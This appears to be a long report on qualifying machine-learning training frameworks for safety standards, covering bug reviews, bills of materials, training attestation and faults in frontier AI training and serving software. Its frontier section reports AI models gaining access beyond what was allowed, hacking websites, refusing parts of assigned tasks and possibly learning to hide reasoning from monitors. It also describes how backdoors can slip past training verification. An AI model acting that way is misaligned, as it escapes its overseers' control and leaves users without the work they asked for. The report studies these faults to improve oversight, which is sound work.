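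A language model could do the first reading much faster, but it might discard relevant issues. If a person checks a random sample of 300 discarded issues and finds none that are relevant, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all discarded issues are relevant. If the model discarded 9,500 issues, that could still be about 95 relevant ones.

The open issues don't include every known bug in an older version. When PyTorch's developers fix a bug in version 2.8, they close the issue, but the bug remains in every device with version 2.7. The manufacturer therefore also has to read the fixes in each later release, and the number of fixes to read grows for as long as the device stays on the old version.

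### Bugs that surface in another component

The 22 dependencies need their own anomaly reviews, and a bug in one of them may be reported only in another project's tracker. Of the 446 bugs that Huang and colleagues collected, 227 (50.9%) surfaced in a different component from the one that caused them, and 162 (36.3%) surfaced in a different layer, as when a driver fault showed up in a library. Sixty bugs originated in NVIDIA's CUDA or cuDNN and surfaced in TensorFlow.

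Users often could not tell which component was faulty, and only 74 of the 446 reports included the user's own guess. A manufacturer that reads only NVIDIA's published list of cuDNN problems could therefore miss reports that other users filed under TensorFlow or PyTorch.

A version incompatible with the rest of the installation was the cause in 312 cases (70.0%), while a bug in a single component was the cause in only 53. Testing each component separately therefore gives weak protection, because components that pass individually can still fail together. Developers introduced 90.8% of the bugs when they set up the software, but about half of the bugs surfaced later, during development.

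Most of these bugs would be more of a nuisance than a danger, since they usually caused a crash or an error message. Only 23 (5.2%) showed up as wrong behavior, such as abnormal accuracy, and another 10 as abnormal data. These counts probably underestimate such bugs, because people ask for help with errors they notice. The proportions may also differ for today's PyTorch, since nearly half the bugs surfaced in TensorFlow and the forum posts end in 2021.

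### Freezing or updating

A manufacturer that has finished its review has a strong reason never to change the framework version. All the evidence concerns PyTorch 2.7.0 with one set of dependencies, and under clause 12 of ISO 26262 that evidence loses its validity when the component changes. But staying on the same version also leaves its bugs and security flaws in place.

PyTorch's recent history illustrates both risks. Versions up to 2.5.1 had a flaw that let a malicious model file run its own code, even when the user chose the loading option that was supposed to prevent this. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but the torch.compile problem that affected OLMo appeared in version 2.7.0. A team that moved to 2.6.0 and stayed there would have avoided both problems, but it could not have known this in advance.

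Newer versions are not always better. In Huang's sample, fixes involved upgrading a component for 188 bugs and downgrading one for 122. One TensorFlow bug existed only in version 1.5, so users could avoid it by upgrading or downgrading.

The risk of keeping an old version of a framework depends on where the framework runs. A training computer that has no internet connection and loads only files the team made can safely keep an old version for years. This isn't safe for a device on a hospital network, and since 2023 US law has required makers of connected devices to plan for fixing security flaws.

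A team can limit the damage by copying a single fix into the frozen version and rebuilding it. Open source allows this without the supplier's help, and developers fixed 30 of the bugs in Huang's sample by rebuilding a component. The team gets the security fix without the thousands of other changes in a new release. But it also becomes the only user of that exact version, which weakens any later argument based on the software's wide use.

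If the team does update, a regression suite can show whether known cases still work. The suite is easy to rerun, but it can miss problems in cases it doesn't test. The team can make the suite more complete by restricting which operators its networks may use. PyTorch has more than 1,200 operators, and a small vision network needs perhaps 40. A short script can reject any model that contains others, and the team can then thoroughly test the permitted ones in the combinations its networks use.

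Change-impact analysis narrows the work further. The team records which functions its program executes, lists the functions that changed between the two versions, and concentrates on those in both lists. The team has to record the executed functions under both versions, because the new one may run the same operator through a function that the old one never called. All 40 operators share some code, such as memory management, so a change there affects all of them.

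This analysis needs source code, which is unavailable for many NVIDIA libraries. If the checksum of such a library changes, the team has to assume that any function in it may have changed. Because many bugs appear outside the component that caused them, the tests should also run on the complete installation.

### Can open source be qualified?

Guo argues that open-source tools have no quality control, let alone qualification. This is too strong for PyTorch, whose developers review changes and run extensive tests. PyTorch lacks evidence in the form a safety assessor needs, especially written requirements linked to tests. Guo does see an advantage in public source code, which lets users validate a tool themselves, though at considerable cost.

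That advantage is smaller for machine learning than for most open-source software. Much of the arithmetic in a GPU version of PyTorch runs in closed NVIDIA libraries, which users can test but not read. Having many users helps mostly with crashes, for the reasons given earlier. Sharing the work is a better argument. If ten companies each spent 26 person-months on the anomaly review estimated above, the total would be 260. If they shared the reading, which takes about 14 person-months, and each did only the assessment for its own product, which takes about 12, the total would fall to 134.

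*LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) proposes such an arrangement for LLVM, the open-source project behind Clang and many other compilers. Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company Woven, points out that many suppliers have already qualified LLVM-based compilers privately, each paying for much the same work. A safety group within the project would write specifications, find missing tests, analyze known bugs and take part in the quality work for each release. It could start with a subset of LLVM, such as the parts for certain programming languages and chips. Machine learning would benefit because Triton and TVM both use LLVM to produce machine code.

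The proposal acknowledges that LLVM is hard to qualify because it is large, changes constantly, has many configuration options and lacks structured evidence of its quality. These obstacles would be familiar to PyTorch's users. Urribarri cites several precedents that differ in who takes responsibility. In the ELISA project, companies work together on methods and evidence for using Linux in safety-related systems, but each company must still make the case for its own product. Ferrocene is a version of the Rust compiler that the German company Ferrous Systems qualifies and supports.

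Ferrocene, a Rust compiler based on LLVM, is the more encouraging example for a training framework. Rust is open source, has a new release every six weeks and had no complete specification. Ferrous Systems wrote one, linked it to tests, and obtained a certificate in 2023 for use up to ASIL D. This suggests that fast-changing open-source software can be qualified, as long as somebody picks a version, writes down what it should do and maintains a list of its known problems. A company can therefore act as the missing accountable supplier for a fee. The missing requirements are harder to supply, because a compiler specification defines what a program means, while one for PyTorch would also have to define how accurate each numerical routine must be.

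Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for shared vehicle software, builds safety work into its development process from the start. Its public process covers ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8926 and the machine learning parts of ASPICE, the car industry's model for assessing development processes. The ASPICE parts include requirements, architecture, training and testing for machine learning models. A carmaker could use this process to organize its training work, but it would still need separate evidence that the framework calculates correctly.

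### Proofs written by an AI model

Part of the missing evidence may soon become much easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding programs many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

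Each proof turns such a test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. The test tries many inputs *x* and checks that the program survives each one. The proof establishes that

for every *x* smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally,

without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. Claude also patched bugs that it found along the way. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines, which is about 750,000 for each test program.

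The text is too long for anyone to review, but no human review is needed because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checked every step. In ISO 26262 terms, Claude is a tool whose errors another tool would very probably catch, so confidence has to rest on the kernel, the statement of the property and the model of the computer, which together are much less to qualify than an AI model.

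Some of these proofs could already help with the software around a training framework, such as the libraries that open images and compressed files. They could also ease the version dilemma, because if an AI model can repeat a proof for each new release within days, an update would invalidate that part of the evidence only briefly.

A proof for a whole training framework is much further away. The existing proofs treat each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, whereas PyTorch normally runs many threads on x86 processors and thousands more on a GPU. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for the complete behavior of one Linux program on x86, which Leip believes is the first published. That program contains all its libraries in one file, but PyTorch loads many of its libraries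 while running.

The property is also too weak to catch the errors that matter most in training. The TensorFlow optimizer that ignored a new learning rate never crashed, so it would have met the condition above. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof would catch the optimizer bug only if someone specified that every update uses the current learning rate.

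Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing such statements is now the bottleneck, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of the work for Python, the language in which most people use PyTorch. AI agents translated the standard Python interpreter, function by function, into the proof language Lean. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, proved theorems about it and had another agent review the result. They have completed 4,071 functions, or 16% of the interpreter, in 613,318 lines. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

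One of the copied functions counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 1 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, it adds 1 to the whole part of (10 − 1 − 1)/3 and returns 3, the count of 1, 4 and 7. Everyone can agree on this answer, but a gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic has several acceptable values, and a specification has to define which. A line-by-line copy of PyTorch's code would not establish which values are acceptable, because it would reproduce any mistake in the original. It could still provide a precise record of one version, against which a team could test the next.

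## Training records and machine learning bills of materials as evidence

A team's review of the known bugs in one PyTorch version counts as evidence for a particular network only if the team can show that it trained the network with that version. Nobody can determine the version from the weights, so the team has to record it at the time of training.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines a trained model: the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers that the run actually drew, the software toolchain and the hardware. For the lane-marking network, a short record with invented values might look like this:

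| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | lane-net 3.2, hash 9f2c…07e1 |
| Data | lane-data version 14, hash 41b7…c3d0, with lists of training and test images |
| Code | Commit 7e3a91c, no uncommitted changes |
| Container image | Hash c08d…5512 |
| Libraries | PyTorch 2.6.0, CUDA 12.4, cuDNN 9.1.0 |
| GPU driver | 550.54.15 |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100, 40 GB |
| Random seed | 1234 for Python, NumPy and PyTorch |
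| Settings | Learning rate 0.01 at the start, 16 images per batch, 200 passes, deterministic mode on, torch.compile on |
| Parent model | None |
| Checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state after every 10 passes, with hashes |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Hashes matter because a file or dataset can change while keeping the same name. The CULane dataset's annotations changed in April 2018, so a record that lists only "CULane" does not show which labels the network learned from.

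The driver needs its own entry because a container image holds the training program and its libraries, while the driver is installed on the machine that runs them.

### What the formats can hold

A machine learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) puts this information into a form that other programs can search. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organization OWASP. Both now cover AI models:

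| Item | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with hashes | An AI package, with hashes |
| Data | Datasets listed in the model card | A dataset package, with a "trained on" link from the model |
| Settings | Named properties | Pairs of names and values |
| Parent model | The component's pedigree | A "descendant of" link |
| Training software | Components, plus a description of the workflow that used them | Packages, plus a build record with "uses tool" links |
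| Seed and training hardware | Custom properties | Build parameters and environment, or free text |

A CycloneDX file describes the model in a model card. The card typically contains the training parameters, datasets and performance metrics, according to the documentation of SBoM, a library for writing such files. SPDX's dataset profile has fields for the data collection process, preprocessing steps, sensors used and known biases.

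A record can follow either format and still be of little use for tracing a bug. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the fields for AI models, and those on training, limitations and standards compliance are all optional. The field for the training process, *informationAboutTraining*, holds free text, so if one engineer writes "PyTorch 2.6" and another writes "torch==2.6.0", a search for one spelling misses the other. A company can avoid both problems by standardizing names and spellings and rejecting any record with an empty field.

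Governments have begun to recommend minimum contents for machine learning bills of materials. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list for AI systems. It includes hashes of the model and datasets, the steps used to label the data, the software that created or modified each dataset, and the author's digital signature. It has no separate element for random seeds, and its hardware element covers the machines the system is deployed on, not the ones that trained it.

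CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partners in July, applies to all software, including AI. It adds component hashes, a signature, and the name and version of the "SBOM tool", which is the program that generated the SBOM, not the framework that trained the model. A team can therefore follow both documents and still lack the information it needs to repeat a training run.

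### How complete published records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's generator, which reads a model's public page and files and scores the record out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

Even these scores overstate how complete the records are, because 20 points are for fields that describe the record itself, such as its format and serial number, and every record had them. Only 39% of the records named a dataset, and only 25% contained any hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

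The generator probably caused some of the gaps. The fields for performance metrics and training information were empty in all 97,940 records, although model pages on Hugging Face can include evaluation results. The study's results therefore reflect both the publishers' documentation and the generator's behavior. They matter most for a team that starts from a downloaded model, because it cannot reconstruct that model's history afterwards, whereas a team that trains from scratch can record everything itself.

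### From a declared list to an attestation

A complete record can still be false. How much a reader can rely on it depends on who made it and what they checked:

| Evidence, weakest first | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declared list | Someone stated how they made the model | The statement may be mistaken, false or altered |
| Signed list | Who stated it, and that nobody has altered it since | The statement may be mistaken or false |
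| Attestation by the training platform | The platform recorded these inputs and outputs | Someone may have compromised the platform |
| Re-execution | These inputs do produce these weights | The training software may contain a bug |

To sign a model, a program computes a hash for each of its files and lists the hashes. The developer signs the list with a private key that nobody else has. A user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The hashes won't match if someone has replaced the weights since the signing, but these checks can't detect that the developer signed the wrong weights.

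An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced. In-toto, an open framework for such statements, records the hashes of each step's input and output files. If the label converter's output has the same hash as the training program's input, the labels did not change between the two steps.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process protects these statements. Build level 1 requires that a statement about the build exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep the signing key out of reach of the code it builds, so that the code cannot forge a statement. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, but a team can treat a training run as a build whose output is the weights.

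Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform on this principle at Ghent University:

1. The user uploads a dataset, a model definition and settings, but no program code.
2. The platform trains the model in a container that it controls, and records the environment and resource use.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs and signs an in-toto statement that links them.
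4. It writes a CycloneDX record that refers to this statement, and signs the record too.
5. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both signatures and compare files with the hashes.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. The greater drawback is that the platform accepts only a few approved TensorFlow workflows, because users who could run their own code might falsify the record. Before using the platform, the lane team would have to persuade its operator to add the team's training program.

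The platform does not check data quality, so it would sign a record for a network trained on wrong labels. Its guarantees also fail if an attacker escapes from the container or steals the signing key.

### Repeating the training

Re-execution is the strongest of the four because the verifier does not have to trust anyone's account of the run. Earlier schemes tried to get this benefit with less computation. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats only the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. Because ordinary training is not bitwise reproducible, the verifier has to accept small differences from the saved checkpoints.

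An attacker can exploit both shortcuts. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. If those points change the weights no more than an ordinary batch does, the verifier has no particular reason to repeat that part of the training. A related scheme, proof-of-training-data, tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. This gives evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but it could miss a few undeclared examples.

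OPEN-1B's training is bitwise reproducible, so an audit needs no error tolerance that could hide such a change. Gensyn published the training data, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To check a step, an auditor loads the state before it and processes the batches from all the original GPUs in turn on a single device. The audit program adds the gradients in the same order as the original cluster, updates the weights, and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

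Auditors have to share the work. At 4.7 million tokens per step, training on 400 billion tokens takes about 85,000 steps. Based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100 GPUs, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, or 2.4 years for the whole run. With one GPU each, 850 auditors could cover the run in about a day if each started from a different checkpoint.

Checking only some training steps provides weak evidence against a single altered step. If auditors check 1,000 randomly chosen steps, they have about a 1.2% chance of including the altered one, and all the other steps would pass. Hashing every step cut training speed on 48 GPUs by 22%.

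*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a client who pays others to train a model and lacks the resources to repeat the work. It needs much less checking, but at least two trainers have to carry out the same training. If they return the same hash, the client accepts the result. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for the first point where the training runs diverged.

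Suppose two trainers disagree after 1,000 steps, and each has saved a checkpoint every 100 steps:

| Round | What the trainers rerun | Last matching hash | First differing hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since they have the checkpoints | Step 400 | Step 500 |
| 2 | Steps 401 to 500, with a hash every 10 steps | Step 430 | Step 440 |
| 3 | Steps 431 to 440, with a hash every step | Step 436 | Step 437 |

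The trainers have now repeated 110 of the 1,000 steps and know that they first diverged in step 437. They send the referee a list of hashes for the operators in that step. Suppose the first difference is in a matrix multiplication, for which both trainers list the same inputs but different outputs. The referee recomputes this one multiplication and sees which trainer is wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof of the training would need no second trainer, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

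Verde guarantees the right result only if at least one trainer is honest. If both trainers cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. The same happens if both honestly run software with the same bug. OPEN-1B's audit has this weakness too, because the original run and the replay both use Gensyn's proprietary RepOps library. The audit shows that Gensyn followed its declared procedure, but it doesn't show that RepOps computes gradients correctly.

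### Tracing a bug to the affected models

For qualification, records are most useful when someone discovers a bug after the model is in use. Suppose PyTorch's developers report that versions 2.5.0 to 2.6.0 computed a wrong gradient for one function, but only with torch.compile on. The lane team searches its records:

| Model | PyTorch | torch.compile | Uses the function | Parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
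| lane-net 3.0 | 2.4.1 | On | Yes | None | Unaffected |
| lane-net 3.1 | 2.6.0 | Off | Yes | None | Unaffected |
| lane-net 3.2 | 2.6.0 | On | Yes | None | Affected |
| lane-net 3.3 | 2.7.0 | On | Yes | lane-net 3.2 | Affected through its parent |
| sign-net 1.0 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes | None | Treat as affected |
| sign-net 1.1 | 2.6.0 | On | No | None | Unaffected |

A search by version number alone would have flagged lane-net 3.1 and sign-net 1.1 unnecessarily. It would also have missed lane-net 3.3, which the team trained with a corrected PyTorch but started from the weights of lane-net 3.2.

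The team must then find the cars that contain these models. A car holds a compiled engine whose hash differs from that of the trained weights. Export, quantization and compilation therefore each need a record of their input and output hashes, so that the team can trace the weights to the engine in each software release.

The team can also use the record to check whether the bug affected lane-net 3.2, by repeating its training with only the correction added to PyTorch 2.6.0. If the new weights are not bit-for-bit identical to the old ones, the team has to reassess or replace the network.

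CISA suggests matching bills of materials against security advisories, but automated searches of this kind will miss many bugs that affect training. A bug that produces wrong gradients is usually not a security flaw and may be reported only in PyTorch's issue tracker. Someone has to add it to the team's own list of known anomalies before a program can match it to the team's models.

Under ISO 26262, a record can show that the team used the tool version and configuration it had evaluated. It does not improve the tool error detection (TD) rating, because recording a run does not check its results. For the TensorFlow learning rate bug, the record would have listed the rate the user requested, not the one the optimizer used, and signing the record would not have exposed the error.

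## Frontier AI training and serving software

ISO 26262 and DO-178C apply to products with a defined purpose, such as a lane-keeping system. No comparable standard covers the software used to train and serve frontier models (the largest general-purpose AI models), although that software does similar jobs. Training frameworks and reward code (programs that score a model's answers) shape what the model learns. Serving software then runs the model for users, as an inference runtime runs a model in a car.

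Much of the public evidence about faults in this software comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This reflects how much the company has published and does not show that its competitors make fewer mistakes.

### Faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the postmortem in which Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults:

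| Fault | Models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, which corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for Opus, August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet |
| A bug in the XLA compiler, which miscompiled an operation called approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

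Top-k limits the next token to the *k* most probable ones, and the approximate version is faster but somewhat less accurate. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The service should choose between the first two. If the compiled code dropped the first token, the service could not choose the most probable one, even though the weights and probabilities were correct.

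Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its scores did not fall. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look unrelated. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced the root causes on September 12, eighteen days after the TPU fault began. By then the company had found that one of the faults also affected Opus 3.

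Evaluation scores are insensitive to such faults. Suppose a model solves 80% of an evaluation's tasks normally and 60% when a fault affects it. If the fault affects 1% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.2 points. By the formula used earlier for road works, distinguishing that drop from chance would take about 630,000 tasks in each of two runs. If the fault affected 16% of requests, each run would still need about 2,600 tasks.

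A second series of complaints, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This time the fault was in the software around the model rather than in the serving layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

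The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Users had the faulty version for 15 days.

Two deliberate changes also made Claude Code worse. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning and added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but it lowered the score by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set run later. Prompt changes can therefore need the same control as code changes.

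### Errors in what training rewards

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehavior. If the reward code penalizes reasoning that shows these signs, the model may learn to leave them out without changing its behavior. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to avoid using it to compute the reward.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely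 or keep secrets. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

This was a silent bug because the reward code still returned valid scores and training continued. It was at least the second of its kind. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a separate error had exposed the reasoning to the reward process in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to the reward process, but Redwood attributes that case to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure.

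Redwood estimates that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a sample of 100 has about a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. The smaller error affected 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had about a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have required 30,000 samples. The inspector would also have to know that the reasoning should not be in those inputs.

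Later models had the problem too. According to a news story carried by Webull, a brokerage, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the leakage at 2.7% or more of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company aims to bring it below 0.1% with new controls. Anthropic would need about 3,000 randomly sampled episodes without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The same story describes a training-data bug that caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviors directly, when it should only have learned to flag them. Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. A faulty loss mask could have this effect. For example, when a training text contains a bad action followed by an admission of it, the mask should restrict the loss to the admission so that the model learns only to admit the action. If the loss also includes the action, the model learns to carry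 it out.

Evaluation software can also fail. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) criticizes Anthropic for overlooking that one evaluation gave its models unintended internet access, which led to three incidents in which the models hacked real websites. The company found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### Diagnosing serving errors with Ekka

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in the serving frameworks vLLM and SGLang. Logic errors in the framework itself caused 30.6% of them, wrong model definitions or settings 25.5%, and faulty kernels 24.5%. The remaining 19.4% came from rounding in logically correct code.

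One error affected Gemma 3, a model in which some layers process only nearby text and others process all of it. vLLM applied the nearby-text limit to every layer. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. In one test, the model had to total a food order with a delivery fee and a tip. It gave the correct answer of $29 with the reference software, but $100 with vLLM after several lines of plausible arithmetic.

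Ekka automates the search for the faulty component. An AI agent matches the parts of the serving framework to those of a reference implementation, then writes code to put their outputs in the same form. For each part, Ekka calculates

*R* = ‖*X*(served) − *Y*‖ / ‖*X*(reference) − *Y*‖

where *Y* is the reference's output at full precision, and the two *X* values are outputs at the lower precision used in practice. A correct part should have an *R* close to 1, because its error is about as large as ordinary rounding. Ekka looks for the first part after which *R* stays above 1.5. If six successive parts have values of 1.0, 1.1, 2.3, 1.0, 3.4 and 3.6, it ignores the brief rise at the third and suspects the fifth.

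The limit separated correct parts from faulty ones well. *R* was at most 1.41 in 99% of comparisons between correct parts, while faulty parts ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094. On 17 reproduced errors, Ekka found the cause 80% of the time on the first attempt and 88% of the time within five attempts, where each attempt could name three suspected causes. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four open errors, one of which is among the 17, and developers confirmed all four.

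These results cover the easier part of the problem. Only 12 of the 17 errors came from the 70 in the study, because many of the other 58 needed special hardware, very large models or rare conditions to reproduce. Ekka also starts only after someone has noticed bad output. It would probably not have found Anthropic's routing error, since Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for faults in how a service coordinates requests. Ekka might have helped with the compiler bug if engineers could reproduce the bug and had a correct version for comparison.

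### Why frontier software might need assurance

A fault in a frontier model's serving software can reach all of the model's users at once, including those who use it through other companies' products. Training errors can spread further, as when one error in reward code affected three Claude models. But a company that runs its own servers can correct a serving fault for everyone within hours of finding it, while a carmaker may need a recall. The case for assurance is therefore stronger for training software, where an error changes the weights and removing its effects may require more training.

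Safety evaluations also depend on serving software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that, unless otherwise specified, its evaluations refer to the final, publicly available snapshot of the model. This identifies the weights, but the 2025 faults changed models' output without changing their weights. The unstable reinforcement learning runs showed that two engines within one company can produce different results from the same weights, and a compiler update alone changed OLMo's evaluation results.

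Most such differences probably do little harm to average performance, and companies also monitor their models in use. This is less reassuring for rare dangerous behavior, which a small evaluation may barely measure and a fault in the monitoring software could hide.

The third reason is that AI systems now do much of the programming. Redwood argues that current models mainly optimize for what training might check, so they are likely to miss problems such as exposed reasoning. The story carried by Webull describes a related example from the August 2026 risk report, in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and the operators did not notice until a manual review three days later.

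AI can also find faults that people miss. When Anthropic reran its automated code review on the change that deleted Claude's reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew the change contained a bug, so the test does not show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on ordinary changes.

### Objections to qualifying it

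Tool qualification requires a stated use and an integrity level, and a general model has neither. The same Claude model may write a poem for one user and control a laboratory program for another. But the training and serving tools have much narrower functions than the model. A top-k operation should return the most probable tokens, and the reward code for a given task should not receive the model's reasoning. Engineers can specify and test both requirements without knowing what users will ask.

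The lack of an integrity level is a harder problem, because that level determines how much evidence is enough. Developers could borrow the idea of a safety element out of context and publish the uses they assume. They would then have to base the required rigor on the worst use they permit, and that rigor might be far too strict for most of the software.

The speed at which the software changes is a good argument against qualifying the whole stack in advance. Claude runs on AWS Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, each with its own compiler and kernels, and a certificate for one version might be outdated by the time it was issued. The argument is weaker against automatic checks that engineers repeat for every run or release. Wen and colleagues already use Plumbline this way at Amazon, and Zhou and colleagues report that ByteDance uses OpGuard in production. Some checks also take little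 effort to build. Redwood guesses that a process for catching exposed reasoning would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

The most serious objection is that correct software can still produce a dangerous model. Anthropic believes that the concerning behavior of Mythos Preview, such as gaining more access than it should when something blocked its work, came mainly from accidental misgeneralization, in which something the model learned from its training tasks carried over badly to real use. The model would have learned the same thing with perfectly reliable training code.

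That limits what tool qualification can achieve, but the two problems are hard to separate. Anthropic also thinks errors in building the training tasks may have contributed. If a grader accepts a wrong answer because it is worded confidently, the model learns to bluff. As with loss masks, whether this is a tool error depends on the grader's specification. Developers also use software to measure misalignment, so they need to trust that software before they can rule out the more serious explanation.

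### What laws and company policies require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process and what the model is designed to optimize for. A reward error could make that document wrong, but the Act does not specifically require developers to check reward code. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model.

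California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 will impose similar duties from January 2027, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws sets specific standards for training frameworks, compilers or serving software. SB 53 defines critical incidents largely by outcomes such as death, injury or loss of control, so a compiler bug that made answers worse for two weeks would not normally count.

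Company policies also focus on the model. In the release process Anthropic describes for Opus 4.6, specialist teams test dangerous capabilities, another team reviews their findings, and the chief executive and a responsible officer decide which protections the model needs. The process resembles the independent review in ISO 26262, but it assesses the model's capabilities, not whether the software that trained and tested it worked correctly.

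### Practices that could transfer

Parts of tool qualification would be useful even without a standard, and companies have begun to use some of them:

| Practice | Application to frontier models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by use | Rate each component by whether its errors could alter training or hide a problem, and who would notice | Proposal |
| Independent evaluation code | Have separate teams write the training graders and the code that scores safety tests | Proposal |
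| Validation with known faults | Feed known bad episodes to a monitor and count how many it catches | Anthropic does this for training monitors |
| Change control | Evaluate each change more broadly and release it gradually | Anthropic has announced this for Claude Code |
| Equivalence tests | Compare the model that users reach with the one that evaluators tested | Amazon checks exported models; a proposal for public services |

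If tools are rated by use, reward code would be TI2, because its errors can change the weights. If nobody checks what it receives, it would also be TD3. Redwood suggests a test that could improve this rating. Engineers replace the reasoning in finished episodes, leave everything else unchanged and recalculate the reward. If an episode's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3, and repeated scoring normally varies by 0.05, the code is responding to the reasoning. The test can miss code that receives the reasoning but happens not to react to the replacement, so engineers should also inspect the inputs directly.

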